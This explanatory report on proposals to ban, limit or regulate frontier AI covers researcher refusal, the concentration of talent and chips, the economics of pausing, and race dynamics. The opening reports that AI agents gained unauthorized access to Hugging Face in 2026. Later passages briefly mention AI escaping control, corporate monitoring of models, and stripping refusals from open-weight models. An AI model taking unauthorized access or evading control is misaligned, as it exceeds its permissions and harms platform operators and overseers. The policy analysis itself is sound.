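# Stopping AI development or regulating it: bans, limits by sector, and refusal by researchers

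## Full ban, limits by sector, and voluntary refusal: what each means

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies build systems that write text and software, answer questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Some researchers, politicians and members of the public think this work has become too dangerous to continue as it is. They worry about risks ranging from AI that helps criminals break into computers to AI that escapes human control. These worries grew in July 2026, when a large number of AI agents (programs that pursue a task on their own) gained unauthorized access to Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The law firm Baker Botts links the incident to a new federal investigation of AI companies in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

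A full ban is a legal prohibition on developing AI beyond a stated level, and it binds everyone in a country or, by treaty, in many countries. A limit by sector or use forbids or restricts AI in one field or for one purpose, such as weapons or hiring, and leaves companies otherwise free to build what they like. Voluntary refusal means that researchers, alone or together, decline to do AI work they think is harmful, and it needs no law. These proposals interfere with different steps in making an AI model, so this section describes those steps first.

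### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. To build one, researchers first choose a design and a training method, testing ideas on small models because mistakes there cost less money. Meanwhile, the company buys or rents specialised chips, often tens of thousands of them, and houses them in data centres. Other staff gather and clean the training data, which includes text, computer code, images and sound.

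The training run comes next. The model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, which start out random. The chips take a stretch of text from the data and compute the model's guess at the next fragment. A program measures the error and shifts each number slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After trillions of fragments, the model predicts text very well. Further training, in which people or other programs grade its results on tasks, enables it to follow instructions and write working code.

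Engineers measure the size of a training run by its compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Several American bills set their threshold at 10^26 operations. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to do that many, while 10,000 such chips running at full speed would need about four months.

The last step is deployment. Usually the company keeps the parameters on its own machines and sells access through an app or a connection to other firms' software. Some companies instead publish the parameters, which makes the model "open-weight" and lets anyone with the hardware run and modify it. Once people have downloaded copies, the company can no longer withdraw the model by shutting off access.

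Voluntary refusal acts on the first of these steps by taking away people. A full ban falls mainly on the training run, which is large, expensive, and hard to carry out by accident. A limit by sector or use applies at deployment. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher at the AI Impacts project, suggests many other ways to intervene, including persuading funders and chip makers to stop helping, regulating the production and sale of chips, and changing scientific publishing so that results spread less. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a bill introduced in March 2026, appears from its title to target the buildings that hold the chips.

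### Four questions that separate the options

A proposal to restrain AI is clearer when its supporters say what it forbids, whom it binds, who enforces it and how it ends. The table gives the usual answers, with ordinary regulation in the last row for comparison.

| | What it forbids | Whom it binds | Who enforces it | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Full ban** | Training beyond a stated level; in some versions, research towards it | Everyone in a country, or in all countries that join a treaty | Governments, with criminal or civil penalties | When legislators repeal it; if it is a pause, on a date or when a stated condition comes true |
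| **Limit by sector or use** | AI in a particular field or for a particular purpose | Those who sell or use AI there | The field's regulator, and the courts | When the regulator or legislature changes the rule |
| **Voluntary refusal** | Nothing in law; each researcher decides which work to decline | Only those who refuse | The refusers themselves, helped by the opinion of colleagues | When they change their minds, or get what they asked for |
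| **Regulation** | Nothing outright, so long as developers meet the conditions | Usually developers above a threshold of size or compute | A public authority; under a voluntary accord, the companies | It has no natural end: the conditions continue with the work |

The column on who is bound is probably the most important. *I Would Have Solved Alignment*, an essay from the AI safety research community, sorts slowdowns the same way. Government enforcement reaches everybody, or at least a large group not selected for concern about the danger. An agreement among companies can bind only companies that already worry about it, and individual withdrawal removes only individuals who do. So a law and a refusal that stop the same number of people have different effects, because the refusal removes the most worried people and leaves the rest working.

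### Regulation in late 2026

Regulation permits AI development but requires developers to meet conditions, such as testing their models, publishing safety plans, and reporting accidents.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, and states have acted without one, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). California requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks. Connecticut enacted a broad AI law in 2026 over the industry's objections, according to *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). Colorado's governor,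 by contrast, signed a replacement for the state's 2024 AI Act in May. The new law relies on giving people notice, and a privacy group quoted in *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) complained that it drops important safety and testing requirements.

A bill that failed in Utah shows what American legislators typically ask of frontier developers. It covered anyone training a model above 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties on firms earning at least $500 million a year. Those firms would have had to publish a safety plan and report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, and whistleblowers would have gained a right to sue. The bill died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act, still pending in Congress,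 uses the same threshold. Its original text would stop states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports, but in November one of its sponsors published an outline that would let stricter state laws stand. Democrats won both chambers in that month's elections, but it is unclear what they will do about AI, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

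The Trump administration prefers voluntary commitments. In June the president ordered a voluntary scheme under which the government examines frontier models before release, and on 29 September he and the heads of six companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes both. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment, keep an internal team that checks the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent committee of the board review the results. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, though Baker Botts note that the president called it "morally binding". It now sets the end of December for the auditor and the internal team, and 31 January 2027 for minimum standards of internal control, according to CNA's *US administration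 officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The January date is also the target for the first board review.

None of these measures requires a developer to ask permission before starting a training run. People who want AI development to stop have much stricter measures in mind.

### Relinquishment, broad and narrow

The debate over how much technology to give up is older than frontier models. In 2000 Bill Joy, a cofounder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, wrote in *Wired* magazine about genetics, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms) and robotics. He feared that an engineered germ, molecular machine or robot that could copy itself might do damage far beyond the laboratory it came from. He proposed "relinquishment", meaning that people should stop developing the technologies that are too dangerous and stop pursuing some of the knowledge behind them. His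 proposal combined two approaches that the table lists separately. He wanted inspections modeled on biological weapons control, though on a far larger scale, and he wanted scientists and engineers to adopt something like the doctors' Hippocratic oath and to blow the whistle on work that broke it.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil replied to Joy that October in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000). He accepted the dangers and said he often defended Joy against people who thought them fanciful, but he considered Joy's remedy too broad. He argued that nanotechnology was the result of a general trend toward miniaturization, which many groups were pursuing for different reasons, so no one could cancel it like a single project. Research that might produce a weapon would also produce treatments for cancer. If respectable laboratories gave up a whole field, he warned, the work would go underground, and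 only terrorists and other irresponsible people would have the expertise.

Kurzweil could accept "fine-grained" relinquishment. His example was a guideline from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, under which engineers would not build machines that can replicate in a natural environment but would continue other work in the field. He also mentioned designs in which a machine must get its copying instructions from a secure central server, so that it cannot replicate by itself. He wanted regulators, technical defences and police surveillance in addition to these narrow prohibitions.

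His evidence that this would be enough was weak. It consisted of the record on computer viruses, where he estimated that defences had kept the damage below a tenth of one percent of the benefit of computers and networks. He granted that computer viruses do not usually kill anyone, but supposed that society would respond much more strongly to something that did. It might, but the virus record is not evidence that the response would come in time.

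The argument carries over to AI only if AI development is as scattered as Kurzweil said nanotechnology was, and if nobody can cleanly separate out the dangerous part. A process that needs ten thousand chips for months may not be that scattered. On the second condition, people who want to ban only superintelligence (AI that exceeds human ability across most or all intellectual tasks) can say they are asking for fine-grained relinquishment, since hospitals and programmers would keep the models they have. Their opponents can answer that companies pursue superintelligence by improving those same general-purpose models, so the ban would block those improvements too. Whether the ban counts as narrow depends on which side is right, a question neither man had to settle in 2000.

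### Hard cases

If a law allows companies to train frontier models only under licence, and the agency in charge never grants one, the country has a full ban in practice. How long it lasts depends on why the agency refuses. If the agency has published a test that a developer could pass with more work, the ban amounts to a pause. If it demands a proof of safety that no one knows how to produce, the ban lasts until someone makes a scientific discovery, which may never happen. Grace's meanings of "slowing down" AI include halting a category of work until there is strong confidence that it is safe, which for some systems might mean halting it permanently. Unlike an outright ban, this kind can end without a vote in the legislature. Officials only have to sign a licence, which makes them a natural target for lobbyists.

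A company's decision to pause one training run fits none of the three options. No law is involved, and no other company has to do anything. The engineers who stop work are following their managers' instructions rather than refusing. The pause is also narrow, because the company may move the chips to a different run the same day and its researchers may keep testing ideas on small models. It lasts as long as the managers want. If the managers acted because their staff had declined to continue, the pause is the result of a voluntary refusal, but an outsider who sees only the announcement may not be able to tell.

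A law that prohibits new models but leaves existing ones in use is a full ban by the definition above, since it prohibits development beyond a stated level, here the level already reached. It is almost the opposite of a limit by sector or use, which allows training but restricts what people do with the result, because it stops the training and lets a bank or an army keep any model it already has. Someone whose main fear is a future system beyond human control would prefer the freeze. It would do little for someone worried about surveillance or lost jobs, because today's models can already contribute to both. The law would also be awkward to draft, because developers can improve an old model by training it a little further, giving it better tools, or letting it compute for longer before it answers, and the legislature would have to say when an improved old model becomes a new one.

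A researcher who moves from capabilities work (making AI more capable) to safety work counts as voluntarily refusing, even if they stay with the same employer, because the definition depends on which work the researcher thinks harmful. But the two kinds of work overlap, so a researcher who makes this move can still speed up the development they wanted to slow. *I Would Have Solved Alignment* points out that working out how to build a safe general intelligence involves knowing how to build one at all, so promising safety research will tend to have uses in capabilities. Safety researchers helped to develop the technique of training models on human ratings of their answers, which did much to turn raw text predictors into products people would pay for. Some safety researchers withhold results because of this overlap. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, announced in 2018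 that it would keep most of its research private by default, and others have urged similar caution about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. *I Would Have Solved Alignment* regards nearly all such withdrawal as a mistake, but doesn't estimate how much it delays AI development.

Licensing causes the most confusion in politics because "stop" and "regulate" sound like opposites, yet a legislator can get from one to the other by small steps. A law could first require developers to publish a safety plan, then require an outside auditor to approve it. Later amendments could require that approval before deployment, then before training, and then raise the standard until no current developer meets it, without anyone proposing a ban at any step. Conversely, a ban feels like no rule at all to companies if its threshold is far above anything they can build today. Some proposals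 openly combine a ban with regulation. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026, would permanently prohibit superintelligence, pause other advanced development until a new federal agency has rules in place, and then require federal approval for deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

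It is more useful to compare such laws by what a developer can do when the authorities have made no decision. The accord, the state laws and the European duties let the developer carry on training, while a ban, a pause or a strict licensing regime requires it to persuade the authorities before it can start.

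## How concentrated AI development is: people, chips and published methods

Some parts of AI development are spread widely and others are highly concentrated. Anyone can read the research papers, but only one company in the world makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Kurzweil objected to giving up nanotechnology because too many groups were working on it for anyone to call a halt. People often say the same about AI, because its researchers are spread over many companies and countries and its methods are public. But a frontier developer needs people, chips and methods, so someone who wants to stop it needs to control only one of them. Whether that is possible depends more on the most concentrated of the three than on how concentrated they are on average.

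### People

Estimates of how many people work on AI differ roughly a thousandfold because they count different jobs. A think tank called interface has traced the job moves of over 1.6 million technical AI professionals, excluding China's domestic workforce. The consultancy BCG (2025) counts 488,000 AI workers in the United States alone. Many of these people presumably fit existing models into a company's software and have never trained a large one.

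Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives a narrower count, limited to people with visible AI output such as research papers, datasets or new models. Its total for 21 countries is about 523,000 people, including 220,520 in the United States. China is missing here too, so the report's statement that the United States has more AI talent than any other country omits the most important comparison. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports a claim by the data company Digital Science that China has more active AI researchers than the United States, Britain and Europe combined. The world total would be at least 900,000 if both counts used the same definition, but they probably don't, so that number is only a rough guide.

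Very few of these people could improve a frontier model. Analysts usually estimate where the strongest researchers work by looking at who publishes at NeurIPS, a selective machine learning conference. The standard sources used to be MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* and its predecessor, which treated these researchers as a stand-in for the top fifth of the field. In the 2019 edition, 59 percent of the sample worked at American institutions and 11 percent at Chinese ones.

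After MacroPolo closed in 2025, Damien Ma and Binyi Yang continued the series in the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026. They sampled more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors at NeurIPS 2025 and found 41 percent working in China and 34 percent in the United States. In 2022 the shares were 27 percent in China and 46 percent in the United States.

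American AI depends heavily on immigrants. Of the researchers in the sample, 57 percent took their first degree in China and 13 percent in the United States. Only 34 percent of the roughly 3,500 who now work in the United States trained there, while 97 percent of the 4,100 who work in China trained in China, according to Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race*. Half the staff of Meta's superintelligence laboratory are Chinese, according to VnEconomy's *Trung Quốc áp đảo nguồn nhân lực AI toàn cầu*, citing The Economist.

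Most Chinese AI researchers who move to the United States stay. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) looked up 100 researchers from China who were working at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions and ten had gone to Chinese ones. Even a few departures can matter a good deal. One of the ten, Yang Zhilin, finished a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and returned to China to found Moonshot AI, whose Kimi models are among the best that anyone can download. The larger change is among younger researchers, who are less likely to leave China in the first place. The share of China-trained researchers who work in China rose from 57 percent in 2022 to 69 percent in 2025. Ma and Yang attribute the rise to a booming Chinese job market and tighter American visa rules.

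The NeurIPS sample does not show that most people capable of building a frontier model are in China, because it includes many academics, who rarely build these models any more. Of the 95 notable models of 2025 in the AI Index, 87 came from industry and one from a university working alone. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together released 42 of the 95. These companies have become more secretive about how they train their best systems, so some of the people who know most about frontier training may not have a recent paper at any conference. Google was the leading employer in the NeurIPS sample in 2022, and Peking University was in 2025. This change probably reflects both the growth of Chinese science and Google's researchers publishing less.

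Company headcounts give a better but still rough idea of the size of the group that matters. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*, which takes the numbers from the company's share prospectus. OpenAI had about 4,500 in March and wanted about 8,000 by the end of the year, according to Fortune (2026), which cites a Financial Times report based on unnamed sources. These totals include lawyers, recruiters and many salespeople. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, found that sales and related jobs made up 31 percent of openings at Anthropic and 28 percent at OpenAI. If Anthropic's existing staff were divided in the same proportions as its openings, about 3,700 people would work outside sales, and only some of them would work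 on making models more capable.

*What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* gives the lowest estimate of how many people have the skills to improve AI algorithms, "hundreds or low thousands", judging by the researchers and engineers at the top companies. It appears on the website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a 2025 book arguing for a worldwide halt to AI development. It also notes that a cautious estimate could be far higher, since some of the world's tens of millions of software engineers could learn these skills. The low figure seems plausible for the people who currently choose the designs and run the large experiments, but much less plausible for everyone who could do so after a year or two of practice. New people are entering the field quickly. The number of NeurIPS authors rose from 9,617 to 25,677 in three years, and nearly half of China's top AI researchers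 are still students, according to the Digital Science figures in VnEconomy's article.

### Chips

The hardware is far more concentrated than the people. Its supply chain starts with lithography, in which a machine uses light to project a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light, and ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that makes machines that use it. Each machine is the size of a school bus, weighs 200 tons and costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

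Fabrication then turns the wafers into working chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI, though its US expansion began operating in 2025. The chips also need stacks of very fast memory right beside them, or they would spend most of their time waiting for data. Three companies make nearly all of this memory: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States.

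Chip design has a little more competition. Nvidia's chips account for over 60 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, and Google's and Amazon's chips make up much of the rest. China's Huawei has a small but growing share.

The United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, but most are unsuitable for training a frontier model, which takes an enormous number of chips for months. The largest AI data centres hold hundreds of thousands of chips. According to Epoch AI's data on who uses AI chips, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent it from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. A government could therefore reach these two developers through the companies that rent them hardware.

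Large data centres are also hard to hide. The website If Anyone Builds It points out that each advanced chip uses about as much electricity as an average American home, so a site with hundreds of thousands of them draws as much as a small city. The power normally arrives on overhead lines, and the heat can be detected from orbit. A state could put the chips inside a mountain and generate the power there, but it would have to bring in fuel. By the website's rough calculation, running 10,000 chips on diesel would take about one tanker truck a day, and 200,000 would take 20. A nuclear plant would not need the trucks, but governments already have practice watching for new nuclear plants.

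This argument depends on training continuing to need a huge number of chips. According to the website, detection looks feasible as long as a leading model takes more than 100,000 of them. But better algorithms keep lowering the number needed for any given level of ability. Many chips are also already in use. The world's AI computing capacity has reached the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s (a common Nvidia chip), enough for about 170 clusters of 100,000. Closing the chokepoints at ASML and TSMC would stop this stock from growing, but someone would still have to monitor the existing chips. Capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. At that rate, roughly 70 percent of the stock is less than a year old, and delaying an embargo on new chips by a year would more than triple the stock it leaves in place.

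China may also escape the chokepoints eventually. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, copying the supply chain would probably take more than a decade, even for a technologically advanced country. Chinese companies are trying. Alibaba has presented an AI chip that it calls the most powerful in China, according to InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026), which links the push for domestic hardware to tighter American export controls. When the United States uses the chokepoints to hold back a rival, it also gives that rival another reason to build a supply chain that avoids them. A joint agreement to halt AI development would not have that effect, at least among countries that trusted it.

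### Methods, and how far the followers trail

The claim that AI is too distributed to stop is strongest for published research. Many of the ideas behind current models are in papers that anyone can read, and *If Anyone Builds It* gives three examples. FlashAttention reorganises one of a model's main calculations so that a chip spends less time moving data in and out of memory. Mixture-of-experts designs divide a model into parts and use only some of them for each fragment of text, so a large model takes less computation to run. GRPO is used in the later stage of training. The model produces several answers to the same question, a program scores them, and training makes the better-than-average answers more likely. A competent engineer can implement all three from their published descriptions.

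Much new AI research comes from outside the United States. NeurIPS accepted 5,823 papers in 2025. AI World reviewed all of them and identified Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco as the three hubs of the research. It also found that researchers at Qwen, Alibaba's AI team, led one of the three best papers. So if the United States stopped publishing, a lot of research would still be public.

Developers usually don't publish the complete method for training a frontier model. In 2025 developers released 80 of the 95 notable models without their training code, and made that code fully open for only four. In 2020 about as many models had fully open training code as had none released. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose their largest models' parameter counts, the amount of training data or the length of training. Other developers can learn from the literature that a technique works,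 but they must find out by experiment how to combine dozens of techniques in a training run that costs too much to repeat often.

Open-weight models fill part of the gap. Someone who downloads one gets the result of a long training run and can modify it, for example by training it further on medical records or removing its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Sheehan and Zhuang report that many American startups now build on Kimi and Qwen because the models perform well for the price. To make the next generation of models, these startups would still need the data, the chips and the practical knowledge of how to run the training.

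A follower can also learn from a closed model by buying access to it. In a method called distillation, the follower sends the model many questions and trains another model to imitate the answers. Anthropic estimates that between 5 and 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were violating its terms of service, probably including AI developers training on its model's answers, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. The estimate covers other violations too, so the amount of distillation is uncertain. But it suggests that keeping a model's parameters secret gives limited protection when the company sells the model's answers to the public.

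All this affects the follower lag, which is how long other developers take to match the leaders' capabilities. To measure it, an analyst chooses a test, notes when a leading model first reached a certain score, and counts the months until a follower's model did the same. If the leader reached that score in January and the best open-weight model reached it in May, the lag at that level was four months. Ma and Yang loosely describe a pattern in which an American company releases a new frontier model every few months and a Chinese open-weight model follows close behind.

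The measured gap between leading AI developers and their followers can depend heavily on the choice of test. Developers can train for popular tests, which makes followers look closer than they are in ordinary use. A lag measured on one kind of task, such as breaking into computers, applies only to that kind of task. *AI Index Report 2026* describes how OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an openly documented model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, matched Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. Careful cleaning and selection of the training data made this possible. Judging by those tests alone, the nonprofit had caught up, but a month of varied work might show that Grok 4 was still ahead.

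Comparing models by their public release dates can also understate the leader's real advantage, because a company may use a model internally for months before selling it. Release delays, which have become more common as companies worry about safety, would increase this error.

Even better tests would not show how fast followers would progress if the leaders stopped, because every measurement of the lag comes from a period when the leaders were moving forward. Followers can read the leaders' papers, train on their models' answers, hire their staff, and see which approaches are worth the money. If the leaders stopped, this help would gradually end, and followers would have to explore on their own. They could presumably still match what the leaders had achieved, since it is easier to do something once someone has shown it to be possible, but getting further might take much longer than the measured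 lag suggests. A four-month lag would therefore mean that followers would catch up about four months after the leaders halted, but not that AI as a whole would then continue at its old speed.

### Research done by AI

AI systems now do part of the work of building their successors. Anthropic says in its prospectus that its Claude models wrote 90 percent of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026, and that its average engineer contributed 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. These are the company's own figures, from a document meant to sell its shares, though companies can be sued for false statements in a prospectus.

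Even if the figures are exact, they measure code, not research. A program can get longer without getting better, and writing the software for an experiment may contribute little to deciding which experiment to do. Revenue per employee is also a poor measure of research, but it grew much more slowly than the 45-fold increase in code. At Anthropic it rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in a year, a little under fivefold, even with extraordinary demand for the company's products.

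The companies' hiring also suggests that AI cannot yet replace the people who improve it, since it would be odd to keep recruiting them in such a competitive market if it could. Anthropic's staff grew more than fivefold while Claude was taking over the programming, and OpenAI's plan to almost double its workforce included researchers and engineers as well as salespeople. But the companies may be hiring because AI has made each person more productive, in which case the hiring could continue until shortly before the people become unnecessary.

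The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that its core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning that AI improves AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. The plan shows that one of the leading employers of AI researchers is trying to depend on them less, but it is not evidence that the attempt will succeed.

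The power of a refusal depends on whether the work still done by humans can go ahead without the people who refuse, not on the share of the work that AI does. Suppose AI does nine-tenths of the steps in every research project and humans do the rest, such as choosing the question and noticing when a result is wrong. If no project can finish without those human steps, the humans can still stop every project. Their leverage would hardly fall as AI's share rose from 50 to 90 percent, but it would collapse once AI could do the remaining steps.

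That version is optimistic because it assumes that everyone refuses. With powerful tools, the few who stay can cover for those who leave. At Anthropic's reported rate, a tenth of its engineers would write four and a half times as much code as the entire present team would have written at the 2024 pace. They could not replace their colleagues' judgement so easily, and judgement may be scarcer than code. Still, a refusal that would have stopped a laboratory in 2024 might need nearly unanimous support to stop one now.

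If Anyone Builds It raises a related concern about enforcement. Once a model can do a good part of AI research, anyone who obtains a copy could use it in place of a research staff, and running a model takes much less hardware than training one. The small number of skilled people would then no longer limit how many groups could work on AI.

### Who can control what

States can control chips more easily than people or published methods. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States could together stop most of the supply of new advanced chips without any other country's agreement. Any state can inspect the data centres on its own territory, but other states can inspect China's only if the Chinese government agrees. Because hardware is so concentrated, a few governments acting together could bring about a halt, and most other governments have almost no say.

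Their control over people is weaker, though it is growing. The United States has for years restricted visas for some Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to military-related institutions. InfoCom reports that China has adopted rules that can keep citizens in the country for months or years if they break export controls in a way that threatens national industrial or technological security. Both governments use these powers to keep knowledge from each other rather than to slow the research, and the American restrictions have probably helped China keep its graduates. A state can more easily control where researchers work than make sure they work on nothing dangerous. A law against certain experiments could do more than these restrictions, mainly because large experiments need chips that inspectors can find.

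Researchers can withhold their labour and whatever they know that nobody has written down. This knowledge has become more valuable because companies now publish much less. When a laboratory published its code and methods, an employee who left took away little that a competitor couldn't read. Companies seem to recognise the change. Fortune (2025) reported that Google DeepMind has used contracts that keep some researchers from joining a rival for six to 12 months. The length of these restrictions may also indicate how quickly the knowledge becomes outdated. The employer keeps the code, the records of past experiments and the finished models when someone leaves, so a group that wanted to withhold a method would have to include nearly everyone who understood it.

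Nobody can recall published papers or the open-weight models that people have already downloaded, so a ban or a refusal that begins today can't take the world back to the AI of 2020. It might still prevent much better models, because large improvements to a downloaded model require further training, which still takes a lot of chips.

Research done by AI is moving control from researchers to whoever owns the models and hardware. A state could still control this research through the data centres, as long as the work needs large ones. Researchers could not stop it by refusing to work once an AI system can do their jobs. Their refusal would therefore have the most influence before such a system exists, while a law controlling chips may still work afterwards.

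## The money at stake, and how companies' voluntary pauses have fared

The companies that build frontier models could stop training them without waiting for a law or for their staff to resign. Some of their chief executives think development is moving too fast, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each paused parts of it. A longer stop would cost them a lot of money, and each company has to guess what its rivals would do in the meantime.

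### What the companies would give up

Anthropic's finances are the best documented because it sold shares to the public in November and had to file accounts first. Its run rate, the current pace of revenue projected over a year, reached $81 billion on 31 October, $10 billion more than a month earlier, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*. Third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year before, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic soars 34% to US$2 trillion valuation on Wall Street debut*.

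OpenAI's revenue figures come from unnamed sources and conflict. One source told Reuters in October that annualised revenue had reached $50 billion and would reach $70 billion by the end of the year, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). But Axios had already reported nearly $70 billion in September, in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026).

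Revenue on this scale hasn't yet made the business reliably profitable. Anthropic had a net loss of $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Xinhua's *U.S. AI startup Anthropic floats shares on Nasdaq with record IPO* (2026). Most of that loss is an accounting effect. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, $72 billion of the first-half loss came from changes in the value of notes and similar instruments, which cost more on paper as the company became more valuable. The third-quarter operating loss was only $567 million. Even so, Goldman Sachs analysts don't expect Anthropic to have a year of positive free cash flow until 2030, so it will probably depend on investors' confidence for some time.

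Much of the money goes into data centres. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77 percent more than the year before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). Anthropic has signed long contracts to rent hardware, worth about $450 billion over seven to ten years, or $45 billion to $64 billion in an average year, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Mowshowitz. Anthropic can't cancel most of these contracts. A short pause in training would waste little of this money, since the company can use the same chips to serve customers. A halt that lasted for years would be much harder to pay for, because customers might move to a rival with newer models while Anthropic still owed the contract payments.

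Investors have already paid for the growth they expect from AI companies. Anthropic's share offering raised $81.3 billion, the most in history, ahead of the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Private sales of shares to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia brought the total above $107 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The offer price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion. OpenAI may list its shares as early as 2027.

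Anthropic's seven founders hold about 10 percent of the company, worth about $150 billion at the offer price, or $21 billion each if they hold equal stakes. The Paypers also expects the listing to make thousands of current and former employees millionaires on paper. Competition for researchers had raised pay well before then. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though a Meta executive replied that only a few senior people could expect that much.

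Shareholders can't simply vote to end a pause at Anthropic. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company says the law requires it to balance profit against a public purpose, and that a company owned by the founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary matters. The financial pressure to keep developing AI comes from the contracts, the need to raise more money, and employees who could leave to work elsewhere.

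### What everyone else would lose

A halt would also delay whatever good advanced AI might do, and medicine is the usual example. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), predicts that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Amodei has a commercial interest in AI, however, and drug trials take years even if AI finds the drug. Medical researchers could also keep using today's models during a halt to frontier training, so they would lose only the extra progress that better models would have brought. But if that progress is large, many people would die because of the delay.

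The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the classic argument about the losses from delay in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He reasoned that advanced technology would let a vast population live well across many galaxies, so every second of delay loses trillions of potential lives. He still concluded that safety matters far more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years. A delay of a few decades wastes a tiny fraction of that time, while a catastrophe that ends humanity loses all of it. He estimated that lowering the risk of such a catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

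This conclusion depends on counting people who might never be born. Bostrom noted in 2003 that someone who cares only about people already alive has much more reason to hurry. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) works out that case. It compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone alive today will eventually die and superintelligence might prevent that.

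About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75 percent. Suppose superintelligence would either kill everyone or immediately end all these deaths. Then waiting another year would save more living people than it would lose only if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.75 percentage points. Waiting is therefore better if a year of safety research would reduce the risk from 10 percent to 8, but going ahead is better if the research would reduce it only to 9.5 percent, even though the remaining risk is enormous.

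Bostrom's own models are more detailed, allowing for people valuing the near future more than the distant future and for life after superintelligence being better as well as longer. He finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. For many of the parameter values he tries, the best policy is to move quickly to general AI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026).

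In a note above the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he warns that the paper leaves out other important considerations, including the view he took in 2003. The answer could also change if doctors learned to slow ageing without superintelligence, because more people would survive the wait.

Both this calculation and Amodei's defence of slowing down depend on how much safety improves per year of delay. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models then were too weak to show the dangerous behaviour that researchers needed to study. He believes an extra year or two would now be very valuable. That seems reasonable for safety research on the models themselves, but a pause in 2023 would also have given governments time to write laws, which they still hadn't finished when the incidents of 2026 began.

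### Why each company expects the others to continue

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses how careful to be. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus care finishes first. The chance of disaster ranges from zero if the winner took complete care to certainty if it took none. A team that is slightly behind can take the lead by being slightly less careful, and its rivals then have a reason to do the same.

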